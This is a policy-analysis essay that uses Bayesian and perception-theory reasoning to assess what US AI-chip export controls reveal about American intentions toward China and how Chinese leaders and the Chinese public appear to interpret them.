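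Beijing might reply that a greedy America would also loosen the controls, to keep China dependent on American chips. That is a reasonable argument, but it also weakens refusals as evidence of greed. An observer who applies it only when Washington sells is using two different estimates of how likely a greedy America is to sell.

Beijing could more defensibly treat the sale of second-best chips and the refusal to sell the best ones as a single greedy policy, since a greedy America might do both. But Beijing would then have to name something else Washington could do that would count as evidence against greed. Jervis recommends that leaders decide in advance what evidence would count for and against their theories.

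Stubbornness alone is poor evidence of bias. Evidence that halves the odds that a state is greedy takes a moderate's belief that it is greedy from 50% to 33%, but a hardliner's only from 95% to about 90%, even though both give the evidence the same weight. *The Price of Peace* (Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun 2019) found a pattern that suggests bias more strongly, in two survey experiments on the American public about the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. People who already trusted Iran changed their minds most, so the signal drove opinions further apart. Different starting points don't easily explain this, because those people had little room to move. Hawks and doves might still have sincerely disagreed about whether a dishonest Iran would have signed, and researchers would have to ask them beforehand to rule that out.

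Another check is whether an observer's conclusion depends on how quickly the evidence arrives. In the earlier example, ten independent friendly acts cut the probability of greed from 50% to about 10%. A Bayesian reaches that estimate whether the acts come together or over ten years, but an observer who dismisses each one as too small to matter still puts the probability at 50% after the tenth.

Jervis also advises leaders to look for beliefs that support the same policy without being logically connected. In the winter of 1939, Finns who thought that giving the Soviet Union a military base would do grave harm also thought that Moscow would back down if Finland stood firm, while those who thought the concession bearable expected Moscow to fight. Yet the harm a base would do to Finland has little bearing on whether Moscow would fight for it. For the same reason, a Chinese official should be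 wary of believing both that the chip controls are malicious and that they are bound to fail, and an American should be wary of believing both that they work and that they don't alarm Beijing.

Public statements are poor evidence for any of these checks. A spokesman who condemns every restriction and dismisses every relaxation may be biased, but a government hoping for further concessions would tell him to respond the same way.

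## Whether the breadth of a control separates the two types

Many critics of the chip controls accept that a frightened America would keep its best chips from the Chinese army, but they object that the controls go much further. They argue that fear would explain a rule aimed at weapons laboratories, but that a rule also covering private AI companies, toolmakers and data centres in Malaysia is hard to explain unless Washington wants to hold China down. Defenders reply that a frightened government would have written the same rules because nothing narrower would have protected it. Even an unbiased Chinese analyst would have to settle this disagreement before drawing any conclusion from the breadth of the controls.

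### Narrow and broad controls compared

In the earlier formula, f was the share of security-seeking Americas that would deny China the chips. To compare two controls, we can give each its own f, the share that would adopt that control. Suppose Beijing again starts with a 0.3 probability that America is greedy. Suppose also that a greedy America would adopt either control if the only alternative were to sell freely.

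| Control | Security seekers that would adopt it | Probability of greed afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow: military users only | 90% | 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.9) = 0.32 |
| Broad: civilian industry, toolmaking and third countries as well | 30% | 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3) = 0.59 |

These inputs are only illustrative. Few people would dispute the 90%, since states rarely arm a rival. There are exceptions, and Kot notes that in the 1980s the United States sold China torpedoes and artillery-locating radar to strengthen it against the Soviet Union. The main dispute is over the 30%. If 80% of security seekers would adopt the broad control instead, the probability that a state adopting it is greedy is only 0.35, and breadth makes almost no difference.

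The assumption about greedy Americas is also doubtful. Washington can choose a narrow control, a broad one or none, and a greedy government that wants to look harmless may choose the narrow one. Suppose that of 100 possible Americas, 30 are greedy and 70 are security seekers. Of the security seekers, 7 sell freely, 42 adopt a narrow control and 21 adopt a broad one. Beijing's conclusion then depends on how many of the greedy Americas choose the narrow control to hide their aims.

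| Greedy Americas that hide | Probability of greed after a narrow control | Probability of greed after a broad control |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.59 |
| Half | 0.26 | 0.42 |
| Seven in ten | 0.33 | 0.30 |

A narrow control should therefore reassure Beijing only if greedy governments rarely adopt one to hide their motives. If many do, a broad control also becomes weaker evidence of greed, because a smaller share of the governments that adopt one are greedy.

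A greedy America that hid its aims by restricting only military users would let Chinese civilian industry grow, which is what it wants to prevent. It might accept this for a few years if it expected to widen the control later. Lists of restricted goods do grow, as Western restrictions on China did during the Korean War, so a short list today gives Beijing little reassurance.

### Telling civilian use from military use

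A broad control is evidence of greed only if the government could have targeted it more narrowly. That depends on what Kot calls dual-use distinguishability, which is how easily a state can tell a technology's military applications from its civilian ones. Distinguishability depends partly on the technology and, Kot argues, partly on the country that has it, particularly how far private companies answer to the state and how closely civilian and military industries are connected.

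A simple calculation shows why this matters. Suppose that selling some chips to Chinese civilian customers is worth B to the United States. There is a probability q that the chips end up with the Chinese military, where they would do harm H. A security seeker should refuse the sale when

q × H > B

If the harm from diversion is 5 times the value of the sale, a security seeker refuses to sell once the chance of diversion is above 20%. If the harm is 50 times the value, it refuses once the chance is above 2%. A greedy America that wants to weaken China may refuse even if there is no chance of diversion, because it counts the civilian customer's loss as a gain. A refusal to sell to civilians is therefore good evidence of greed only when Washington believes that diversion is unlikely and that the harm would be modest.

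American policy has changed with officials' confidence in the distinction between civilian and military trade. Kot describes a period after the Korean War when Washington embargoed all trade with China because it assumed that any Chinese gain would eventually strengthen the army. After the Tiananmen crackdown of 1989, the United States stopped selling China arms but wanted to keep selling it computers, so it needed a way to separate the two. From 1996, civilian buyers in China could import American computers rated at up to 7,000 million theoretical operations per second without a licence, while the limit for military buyers was 2,000 million. A 2007 rule made the distinction between these buyers explicit. In 2020 the United States exported about $22.6 billion of controlled dual-use goods to China, and nearly 98% of them went without a licence.

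By then the distinction was already hard to maintain. China had made military-civil fusion a national strategy in 2016, and Washington responded by restricting more companies by name. Kot counts 132 Chinese names on the Entity List for military end use in May 2019 and 712 in March 2025. Military end use accounted for about two thirds of the additions in that period, while diversion to Russia accounted for only 130 names. The October 2022 rule went further and applied to the whole country.

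Kot cites two figures that point in opposite directions on whether a narrower rule would have worked. According to official Chinese sources, less than 3.5% of the relevant civilian companies took part in military development and production in 2016, so a country-wide rule affects many companies that do no military work. But researchers who examined AI contracts that the Chinese military published in 2020 found that private companies made up about 61% of the known suppliers. Two thirds of these companies had been founded since 2010, and most were small, so American officials would struggle to keep a list of them up to date.

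Chinese leaders know more about diversion than American officials do. If they know that a retailer keeps its chips in its own servers, they will think that q is low for that retailer, and may see malice in a rule that restricts it as tightly as a weapons laboratory. But they have also spent years urging civilian companies to help the armed forces, so they should expect foreigners to assume that those companies do. Sullivan makes this assumption in a *Foreign Affairs* essay, writing that China has "no meaningful separation between the military and civilian realms".

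Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, gives a sceptical reply in *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework*. He calls military-civil fusion a vague policy and says that every country's military draws on civilian technology, including America's, which Chinese planners took as a model. This is a fair objection to treating the slogan as proof of diversion, but it doesn't show that diversion is rare. A country can also be frightened by a rival's practice even if the same practice seems harmless at home.

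Kot also concedes that hostility could cause both the restrictions and the belief that civilian and military uses are inseparable. A government that had already decided to deny everything would find it convenient to conclude that it couldn't tell users apart. To rule this out, a researcher would need to compare two periods in which the United States was equally hostile to China but could distinguish Chinese users more easily in one than in the other. Until someone does that, Beijing has some reason to doubt American officials who say they had no narrower option, even if those officials are sincere.

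### When general AI capability is the threat

Distinguishing users helps only if some users are safe to supply. An American government might fear Chinese AI no matter who builds it. Kot points out that many of China's leading models are open, so anyone can download and adapt them. If a shopping company trains such a model, the army can adopt it without using the company's chips. For a government with this fear, q is close to 1 for any customer able to train a leading model, and a list of military users would not be enough.

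The controls on toolmaking make sense on the same view, though a greedy government would want them too. A government that doesn't want China to have advanced chips gains little by refusing to sell them if China can soon make its own. Kot quotes two export control specialists, Martijn Rasser and Kevin Wolf, who read the October 2022 rule as treating China's ability to make advanced chips as a risk "regardless of any particular application, end user, or end use".

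The reach into third countries is easier to explain. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS decided in 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014. A Chinese company that couldn't buy a chip could therefore rent the same chip abroad. Closing this gap adds little to what the original ban revealed about US intent. But Washington took four years to close it, which doesn't suggest it was determined to deny Chinese industry computing power whatever the consequences.

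Whether the remote-access rule is broad depends on what the government is worried about. If the worry is weapons laboratories, the headquarters test that Morrison Foerster describes is very broad, because it covers customers with no link to the military. The rule fits better if the worry is the training of powerful models, because its threshold of computing power is high. Even then the fit is imperfect, because many small Chinese customers of one data centre might reach the threshold together.

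If Beijing believes that American leaders fear AI in general, it should put the share of security seekers that would adopt a broad control nearer 80% than 30%. Beijing would then learn very little from a control's breadth, but it would hardly be reassured. Triolo reports an argument among American officials that the first country to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would gain a decisive military advantage. On this argument, the winner could subdue the loser and even force a change of regime. A security seeker who believed this would want to be first to prevent China from doing it to America, while a greedy state would want to do it to China. Both would deny China as much computing as they could, and a Chinese leader who couldn't tell them apart would have good reason to be afraid.

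Triolo doubts the premise, writing in 2026 that there is no evidence that any military has gained a decisive new capability from an advanced generative model. This does little to show that the fear is insincere. The controls concern what AI might do in five or ten years, and a frightened government would want to act before there was evidence. It is a stronger criticism of the policy, because policymakers have to weigh an uncertain future danger against certain present harm.

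### What American officials said they wanted

Officials' descriptions of the policy don't all support the same conclusion. Three weeks before the first rule, Sullivan (2022) said in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan at the Special Competitive Studies Project* that the United States should keep "as large of a lead as possible" in foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips, replacing the earlier aim of staying a couple of generations ahead. He also said the restrictions on Russia had shown that export controls could impose costs on adversaries as well as prevent harm.

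Sullivan (2022) used the phrase "small yard, high fence" to describe the rule five days after it came out, in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on the Biden-Harris Administration's National Security Strategy*. The yard is the set of controlled technologies, and the fence is the strictness of the controls. He called the restrictions carefully tailored and listed the weapons they were meant to hinder. He also said, of American foreign policy in general, that the United States would always seek "to defend, not dominate".

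The two formulas are logically compatible, because one concerns how many technologies to control and the other how far ahead to stay in each. In practice they conflict when the technology is a chip that nearly every industry uses. Even if the list of controlled items is short, a maximal lead in chips affects China's medical and retail industries as well as its missiles.

Beijing should give almost no weight to the phrase about a small yard, because either type of government would call its yard small. The remark about the lead is more informative, because a government trying to look harmless would have avoided it. A policy of staying two generations ahead lets the United States sell a chip once it is old enough, but a policy of staying as far ahead as possible has no such limit, and any Chinese progress counts as a setback. A government that feared only particular weapons would be unlikely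 to describe its aim that way, while a greedy government might well do so, as might one that thought every extra year of lead made it safer. The remark therefore makes a limited fear less likely, but it doesn't help Beijing tell a general fear from greed.

Triolo argues that the yard was never small, because officials treated computing, biotechnology and green technology as matters of national security and so drew in whole supply chains for semiconductors, medicines, wind turbines and batteries. Sullivan did call leadership in all three fields a national security imperative in his September speech, which gives Triolo some support. But much of what Sullivan said about biotechnology and clean energy concerned investment at home, and his examples of technologies that required the largest possible lead were chips. Triolo is more persuasive when he complains that officials never properly defined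 "advanced". The October 2022 rule set the limit for logic chips at the 16- or 14-nanometre generation, when leading manufacturers were already at 7 and 5.

The limits also kept changing. Nvidia twice designed a chip to comply with the rules, and both times Washington later changed its mind about the chip. Beijing could reasonably conclude that complying with the current limits gives no protection against later ones. But a fearful government would also have responded to changes in how AI uses chips. Triolo himself notes that the H20 turned out to be well suited to inference (running a trained model), which had become more important to AI since the earlier rules.

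In April 2022, before there were any broad chip controls, Jon Bateman called official goals "dangerously vague and open-ended" in the Carnegie Endowment's *U.S.-China Technological “Decoupling”* (2022). American law let officials restrict technology by invoking elastic ideas such as national security, so no one could tell from the law where the restrictions would end. He urged Washington to choose limited aims and announce them, partly to steady expectations in China. After the October rule, in a passage that Kot quotes, he judged that the economic harm to China would be "well out of proportion" to the military and intelligence concerns that Washington had cited.

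Officials replied mostly by restating their purpose. In November 2022 Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, said that the United States was not seeking to decouple from China. Yellen went further in April 2023, saying that the government would act on security concerns even at a cost to the American economy, that it did not aim to gain a competitive economic advantage, and that its measures would be narrow in scope (*Remarks by Secretary of the Treasury Janet L. Yellen*). A week later Sullivan promised that the controls would stay focused on technologies that "could tilt the military balance" (Export Compliance Daily, *National Security Adviser Explains Delay on Outbound Investment Rules*, 2023). He also denied that there was a technology blockade and spoke of a "narrow slice" of technology (South China Morning Post, *Washington's new China narrative is meant to reassure the world economy*).

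Yet in the same Brookings speech, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on Renewing American Economic Leadership* (2023), Sullivan said that Chinese subsidies had helped to erode American competitiveness in critical technologies and that economic integration had failed to restrain China's military ambitions. The first complaint could come from a government that mainly wanted to stay richer than its rival, while the second is what we would expect from a security seeker that had tried trade and become disillusioned. Sullivan didn't give the lost competitiveness as a reason for the chip controls, but a suspicious reader in Beijing could easily connect the two.

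These replies don't answer Bateman's point about limits. In October 2024 Sullivan said the yard was small and the government was not looking to expand it "needlessly", according to Medill on the Hill's *Sullivan reiterates de-risking instead of decoupling Chinese trade, underscores export controls* (2024). That wording left Washington to decide which expansions were needed, and about six weeks later it widened the controls again. A stated limit would have been more informative because Beijing could have seen whether Washington broke it.

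Exemptions are harder to fake than speeches, but only some help separate the types. An exemption for consumer chips spares Chinese households and also protects American sales, so a greedy government might grant it for the money. Beijing learns more from an exemption that helps Chinese industry and earns Americans little. The exception for recommender systems in the November 2026 rule only partly qualifies, because it also benefits the data centres' owners and their American chip suppliers.

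### Denial with and without an exit

Thomas Schelling argued that a threat needs an assurance that complying will avert the punishment. A guard who shouts "stop or I'll shoot" will stop an intruder only if the intruder believes the guard won't shoot if he does. Similarly, denial can work as leverage only if China expects the controls to ease when it does what Washington wants. Otherwise, it has no reason to make a concession.

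Suppose the controls cost China 10 and the concession that Washington wants would cost it 3. Washington would lift the controls with probability p if China made the concession and with probability r if it didn't. The concession is worthwhile for China if

(p − r) × 10 > 3

If p is 0.5 and r is 0.1, the concession has an expected gain of 4, so China should make it. If the controls are permanent, p and r are both 0 and the concession is wasted. It is also wasted if both are 0.5, because the outcome then depends on American politics rather than on what China does. A government can therefore lose its leverage by relaxing its controls unpredictably, as well as by never relaxing them.

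A genuine condition for lifting the controls would separate the types better than a narrow list does. A security seeker afraid of particular weapons would be glad to sell once it could verify that the chips were in civilian hands. A greedy state would be reluctant to promise this, because if China complied, the state would have to sell or break its word. The United States once had a similar arrangement on a small scale. Kot describes a programme, created by the 2007 rule, that let trusted civilian buyers in China receive certain goods without a licence.

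Officials have offered little of the kind for the most advanced chips. Yellen said that security measures had to be "readily adaptable when circumstances change", but she didn't say there what China could do to change them. The H200 rule of January 2026 set conditions for exporters and buyers but none for the Chinese government. It worked more like the old sliding scale, under which a chip becomes available as American technology advances. Triolo favours a clearer version, with performance thresholds that officials update regularly. Such a scale would make the controls more predictable and let Chinese industry keep advancing, but it would give China no way to close the gap by behaving well.

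The lack of an exit is still weaker evidence of greed than it looks. A government that fears Chinese AI in general has little to ask for, because China can't prove that its civilian models will never serve its army, and it can't give back what its engineers have learned. Bateman adds that American leaders like to preserve their discretion and struggle to make commitments that outlast their administration. A security-seeking president might therefore name no condition because nobody in Beijing would believe the next president would honour it.

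Since 2025 Washington has also eased export controls in return for Chinese concessions. CSIS writes that officials had never bargained with such controls before, and had adjusted them only when a rival's behaviour changed, when new technology reduced the risk, or when a new threat appeared. In the spring of 2025, after China restricted rare earths, the United States restricted chip design software and ethane, a raw material for plastics that has no clear bearing on national security. In June it agreed to lift the new restrictions in return for Chinese export licences. In the autumn truce, China suspended its latest rare-earth controls in exchange for the suspension of the affiliates rule, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* (2025).

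The ethane restriction met Schelling's requirement, because China knew what would end it and it did end. But it reveals little about whether the United States is greedy, since any government that needed rare earths might have imposed the same restriction. Trading away a control that officials had called essential to security is more revealing. CSIS argues that such trades give both rivals and allies a rational reason to question whether the controls are legitimate.

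A trade of this kind suggests that American officials were less afraid than they had claimed. Suppose it leads Beijing to lower its estimate of the share of security seekers that would adopt a broad control from 30% to 15%. Under the formula, the probability it assigns to America being greedy, given the original broad denial, then rises from 0.59 to 0.74. A concession on chips can therefore make Beijing more suspicious of the controls that remain. The inference is weaker if what America gets in return also matters for its security. Triolo says that all American missile guidance systems contain rare-earth magnets, so a frightened government might accept some risk from Chinese chips to keep making missiles.

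Denying the chips now also uses up leverage. *Decoupling Wastes U.S. Leverage on China* (2023), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, recommended keeping China dependent on American technology so that the United States could cut it off when necessary. A greedy government might want that dependence too. If a greedy United States would have had a 40% chance of continuing to sell in 2022 to preserve it, the probability of greed after a broad denial falls from 0.59 to 0.46.

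## What Chinese statements, surveys and behaviour show

The arguments so far concern what Beijing should conclude from the chip controls. It is harder to establish what Chinese leaders did conclude, because they keep their deliberations secret and often gain by misstating their views. Their public statements are the weakest evidence. Scholars' comments and opinion polls are somewhat better, and China's conduct when Washington tightened or loosened the controls is probably the best. Most of this evidence is about what Chinese people think the United States is doing, with very little about why they think so.

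### Official statements

Five months after the first chip rule, Xi Jinping told delegates at an annual political meeting in Beijing that Western countries led by the United States were engaged in "all-round containment, encirclement and suppression of China", according to RTHK (2023), Hong Kong's public broadcaster. He said this had created severe challenges for China's development. McDonald (2023), in *Xi accuses Biden of a 'containment' strategy that poses 'unprecedented, severe challenges'*, took the speech as a sign that Chinese leaders really think the United States is trying to sabotage their country.

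Chinese leaders may well believe that America is greedy rather than frightened, but Xi's speech is poor evidence of it. A government that thought America was merely frightened would also have had reasons to talk about containment. Accusing America of containment shifts blame for a slowing economy to foreigners and helps to justify spending on domestic chips. Admitting that American fear was sincere would weaken China's case against the controls. Suppose a Chinese leadership that thought America greedy would certainly make the accusation, and one that thought it frightened would make it nine times in ten. An outsider who had put the chance that Beijing thinks America greedy at 50% should then raise it only to about 53%. Xi rarely criticised the United States by name, so his remark deserves a little more weight than a spokesman's.

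Xi's charge of "containment" is also ambiguous, because either a greedy or a security-seeking United States could have adopted that policy. A fearful security seeker would try to contain a rival that it thought was probably greedy, as the United States did with the Soviet Union.

The differences between the ministries' reactions in 2026 are more useful than their content. In June, after the guidance on Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, a commerce ministry spokesperson accused the United States of abusing export controls in the name of national security and urged it to correct its practices. *China says US abuse of export controls disrupts global semiconductor industrial, supply chains* (2026) reports no threat of retaliation. In November, after the remote-access rule, the same ministry promised countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes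 US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Xinhua reported that the foreign ministry went further the same day, accusing Washington of unjustifiably suppressing China's high-tech industries.

So Beijing complained about a clarification and threatened to retaliate against a new restriction. This suggests that its officials could tell the two apart, and makes it less likely that they misread the June guidance as a major new measure. In November, the commerce ministry also said that the rule departed from a consensus between the two presidents and asked Washington to return to consultation. If Beijing had concluded that American intentions were hostile, it would have had little reason to ask, unless it was trying to gain time or addressing other countries.

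### The Shenzhen meeting

Donald Trump flew to China two days after the department filed the November rule. Xi met him at Shenzhen airport, the first time he had greeted a foreign leader at an airport since taking power in 2012, according to Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Their meeting on 19 November settled nothing about chips. George Chen, a consultant who was in Shenzhen, told Ng that progress was easier on farm trade than on AI and semiconductor controls, and that both sides might want easy results first.

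The Chinese account of the talks included a pledge to cooperate more on AI, and Xi said the two sides should manage any disagreements they couldn't resolve right away (China Money Network, *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties*, 2026). Trump said afterwards that he and Xi had discussed AI and that he had mentioned the recent resignation of Nvidia's chief executive (Diniar, *Bahas Peluang Ekspor Cip ke Tiongkok, Trump Akui Sempat Singgung Mundurnya Bos*, 2026).

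When a reporter asked Trump the next day whether he was thinking of easing the chip bans, he answered that the two governments were discussing "a very comprehensive deal". He later said that America wanted to sell China only older chips and didn't mind "if none go" (AsiaOne's *Trump says only older chips should be sold to China* (2026)). He added that China would make its own chips if America didn't sell them. Beijing could learn from this that Washington might still trade away parts of the controls, but not why Washington had imposed them, because a frightened government and an ambitious one would both prefer to sell older chips.

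China's next move was mild. On 24 November, a week after threatening countermeasures, the commerce ministry extended its suspension of a ban on selling the United States gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in chips and weapons. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) gives the new expiry date as 27 January 2027. The extension lasts two months, compared with a year for the previous suspension, so Beijing kept the option of restoring the ban soon after the trade truce expires on 10 January.

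Restraint of this kind would be wasted on a greedy America that could not be influenced, so it counts slightly against the view that the November rule had convinced Beijing it faced such an America. But China might also have extended the suspension even if it was certain of American greed, to keep its tariffs low while it built up its own chip industry.

### What Chinese scholars make of the controls

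Zhu Feng, dean of international studies at Nanjing University, called the Shenzhen meeting the friendliest of the year but said, in comments carried by China Money Network, that it would not alter America's fundamental choice to compete with China. His remark describes how firmly Washington was committed to competition, and that commitment could come from lasting fear as easily as from lasting ambition.

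In The Carter Center's *The Sun Never Sets on U.S.-China Rivalry w/ Sun Chenghao*, Sun, who studies the United States at Tsinghua University, says that for decades Beijing put development first and tried to stop crises such as the 1999 bombing of its Belgrade embassy from defining the relationship. He says the trade war, technology restrictions and American talk of strategic competition in the late 2010s convinced a growing number of Chinese policymakers and scholars that the rivalry would last. He thinks the later semiconductor controls, and what Beijing sees as a growing effort to contain China technologically, turned Chinese policy towards self-reliance and endurance.

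His account is the most direct evidence here that denial changed Chinese beliefs, but he dates the main change to several years before October 2022. He also attributes it to three causes acting together, so we cannot tell how much of it the technology restrictions caused. If suspicion was already high by 2022, the chip controls had less room to raise it.

Sun also says that Chinese policymakers came to see competition as "structural". Offensive realists use the word to mean that a rivalry would continue whatever either government wanted. If Chinese officials mean the same, they have concluded that American hostility will last, but not that America is greedy. They could equally mean an ambition that every American president shares.

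Domestic politics appears more clearly than fear in Chinese explanations. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the investment bank Natixis, told China Money Network that officials in Beijing see divisions inside the Trump administration as a driver of the latest curbs, which gives China a reason to stay on good terms with the president. Her account is second-hand, and she is a foreigner. If it is accurate, those officials are avoiding the error Jervis warned of, mistaking another government's quarrels for a plan, and they should infer less about American aims from each new rule.

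Sun likewise describes foreign policy under Trump as highly personalised, and says many Chinese scholars don't expect written strategies to reflect how Washington makes decisions. An analyst who holds that view has less reason to treat a detailed regulation as a statement of national purpose.

Chinese analysts can imagine a security seeker that restricts exports. Zhou Mi, a researcher at a trade institute under China's commerce ministry, told Global Times that China's own mineral controls safeguard national security and help to prevent instability. When China suspended its wider mineral ban, it kept the ban on sales to American military users. A Chinese official who attributes Chinese controls to security and American controls to malice may be biased, or may think the American controls go too far. However, China's mineral ban also covered civilian buyers until China suspended it.

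These scholars work for state universities and institutes and speak on the record, which limits what they can say. A Chinese academic who thought the American fear was reasonable would take some risk by saying so to a foreign interviewer.

### What the polls measured

Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) has published three online polls of Chinese adults. In CISS's *Chinese Outlook on International Security* (2025), 78.84% of respondents agreed that the core of American strategy was "attempting to contain China's development and rise". 12.95% agreed that the United States hoped for healthy competition, and 14.88% agreed that it hoped to cooperate for common prosperity. The figures total more than 100%, so some people must have agreed with more than one statement.

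The Carter Center, an American non-profit, and Emory University asked Chinese respondents whether the United States threatened China's national security. The share who agreed rose from 61% in the summer of 2025 to 73% in the following autumn and winter, according to the Carter Center's *Threat and Opportunity*. *Chinese Public Wants a Balanced Approach to the United States*, by Kafura, Smeltz and colleagues, reports a separate poll in which 17% of Chinese respondents saw the United States as a friend.

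| Fieldwork | Respondents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | 2,661 | Favourability towards the US: 2.19 out of 5 |
| April 2024 | 2,662 | Favourability: 1.85 out of 5 |
| April to June 2025 | 1,002 | 17% call the US a friend |
| July and September 2025 | 2,000 | Favourability: 2.38 out of 5; 78.84% say it tries to contain China |
| July and August 2025 | 1,428 | 61% call the US a security threat |
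| October 2025 to January 2026 | 2,506 | 73% call the US a security threat |

No published poll in the CISS series measured Chinese beliefs about American motives both before and after a chip control. The first was taken in November 2022, a month after the first rule, so it can't serve as a baseline. According to CISS's *Chinese Outlook on International Security* (2023), 36% of respondents to that poll blamed US-China tension on American factors alone, and 34.5% blamed conflicting interests. Fewer chose a lack of mutual trust, the answer closest to a spiral explanation.

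The closest comparison of opinion before and after October 2022 comes from other pollsters. The Carter Center cites a Eurasia Group finding that 39% of Chinese respondents viewed the United States favourably in 2020, and its own poll with Emory found 23.5% in 2024. The fall is large, but the pandemic, the war in Ukraine and a crisis over Taiwan all came in between, and the two pollsters may have reached different kinds of people.

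Later changes in favourability towards the United States don't follow the controls closely either. It fell between the first two CISS polls, while Washington was tightening the chip rules. CISS's *Chinese Outlook on International Security* (2024) also lists among its main findings a belief that the United States was trying to suppress China's development. Favourability recovered in 2025, when Washington blocked the H20 chip and then allowed it again. CISS interviewed people before and after that reversal, in early July and in September, but reports the two rounds together.

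The Carter Center's autumn poll was under way when Trump announced on 8 December that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China. Comparing interviews from before and after that day could show how the Chinese public interpreted the concession, but the published results don't include this comparison. They show only that more people saw a threat in the autumn poll than in the summer one. Other events may have contributed to that increase. Between the polls, Washington extended its restrictions to affiliates of companies it had already listed, and the two countries came close to a new trade war. Some of the increase may also come from changes in wording, because the summer poll was a pilot used to refine the questions.

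Chips don't appear to dominate what the Chinese public thinks about the United States. When CISS asked for the most important factor in US-China relations, 51.95% chose economic and trade interests and 7.65% chose technological competition. Respondents did rate "technological blockade and decoupling" as a serious threat, at 3.28 out of 5, slightly above the situation in the Taiwan Strait. Among people who told the Carter Center that the United States was a threat, 83% cited Taiwan and 80% cited international economics and trade. In the poll by Kafura and colleagues, 21% named American economic restrictions as the main influence on China's economic outlook and 19% named youth unemployment, according to the research organisation NORC, which published the questionnaire. Respondents could have taken "restrictions" to mean tariffs as easily as chip controls.

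Believing that the United States is trying to contain China also doesn't rule out optimism about relations. Nearly half of the CISS respondents in 2025 were optimistic about relations over the next five years. If CISS put both questions to the same people, at least a quarter of them held both views. These people evidently don't regard the United States as an enemy that nothing could satisfy.

### News and opinion

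CISS ran a small experiment in the 2025 poll. It showed some respondents positive, negative or neutral news reports about US-China trade, showed others nothing, and then asked everyone to rate the United States out of 100.

| News shown | Average rating of the US |
|---|---|
| None | 40.67 |
| Positive | 48.05 |
| Neutral | 49.82 |
| Negative | 35.27 |

Positive and neutral news raised the rating by more than negative news lowered it. Mercer predicts the opposite, but a suspicious observer who follows Bayes' rule would react as these people did. However, the ratings measure warmth towards the United States, which can increase without any change in beliefs about its aims. Oddly, neutral news raised the rating slightly more than positive news did. The people who saw no news may have answered with the usual hostile coverage in mind, so any calm report was an improvement.

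Polls of the Chinese public may partly measure the official line. In the experiment, the gap between the neutral and negative groups was about 15 points. The rise in American favourability from 2024 to 2025 was about 13 points when converted to the same scale, so a change in the tone of Chinese news could account for nearly all of it. In the 2025 poll, 80.55% of respondents said they learned about other countries from news reports, most of which the government controls.

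A better experiment would tell some Chinese respondents about a control on military users and others about one that also covered civilian industry, and then ask both groups why America had imposed it. Comparing the two groups' answers would give the first direct measure of how much a control's breadth affects what Chinese respondents infer about American intent, though it would not show what Xi thinks.

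### Loosening as a test

If Beijing learns about American aims from being denied chips, it should also learn something when Washington eases its controls. Washington did so for the H20 and the H200, and Beijing reacted coolly both times.

In mid-July 2025 Nvidia announced that it expected to receive licences to sell its H20 chip in China again. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned the company to explain alleged "backdoors" in the chip, meaning hidden ways for outsiders to track it or shut it down. The regulator pointed to American legislators who wanted exported chips to report their location. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. The authorities then discouraged Chinese companies from buying the H20.

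The H200 is much more powerful but met a similar reception. Some Chinese commentators called the offer a trap, meant to keep Chinese developers dependent on American chips and to take customers away from Huawei and other domestic chipmakers. Stan (2026) reports in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that the licensed chips were still not reaching Chinese buyers in September 2026.

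The Chinese commentators had some evidence for seeing hostility in both a refusal and a sale, though an observer who does so may be biased. Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, said on television in July 2025 that Washington was selling China only its fourth-best chip and wanted Chinese developers to become addicted to American technology. Governments don't usually admit to such aims, so his remark was more informative than an ordinary statement of good intentions.

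Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) draw nearly the opposite conclusion from the same concession. They argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that repeated loosening of the controls, including permitting H200 sales, suggests the United States has not consistently adopted a racing posture. They reason that a country determined to reach superintelligence first at any cost would hardly sell its rival powerful chips. They also don't yet see secrecy and technology controls like those of the nuclear arms race.

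The two readings are more compatible than they look, because they rule out different things. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Beijing thinks America could be one of three types. The first is greedy and wants China as far behind as possible, so it would loosen the controls only 10% of the time. The second is also greedy but wants China to depend on American chips, so it would loosen them 80% of the time. The third is a security seeker and would loosen them 50% of the time.

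| Kind of America | Before the loosening | After the loosening |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy, wants China far behind | 15% | 3% |
| Greedy, wants China dependent | 15% | 25% |
| Security-seeking | 70% | 72% |

Beijing can now almost rule out the possibility that America wants to race ahead at any cost, as Rendall and colleagues suggest. But it has also become more worried about dependence, as the commentators were, so its overall estimate of greed has fallen only from 30% to 28%. A rational Beijing that took the dependence motive seriously might therefore respond coolly to the H200, so a cool response isn't good evidence of bias.

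Rendall and colleagues wrote in October 2026, the month before Washington restricted remote access to chips. They claimed only that the racing posture was inconsistent, so the new rule doesn't refute them, but it gives Beijing a new reason to doubt them. They also think China does not yet talk or behave in public as if it were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, and they fear that the idea of a race could push it into one. If they are right about China, four years of chip controls had not convinced its leaders that they had to race. That judgement could be wrong if China has secret programmes.

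Beijing had other reasons to turn the chips down. Chinese chipmakers need customers in order to improve, and every H200 sold to a Chinese company might replace a domestic order. Officials may also have hoped that appearing indifferent would get them a better chip. Beijing could have had any of these motives whether or not it thought America was greedy.

### Self-reliance and doubt about supply

China's spending on its own chip industry is the costliest evidence of what its leaders believe, and the hardest to interpret. The national chip investment fund raised about 139 billion yuan in its first round in 2014, about 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024, slightly more than the first two rounds combined. A government might spend this much because it was convinced that America wanted to hold it down, or merely because it doubted that it could go on buying chips.

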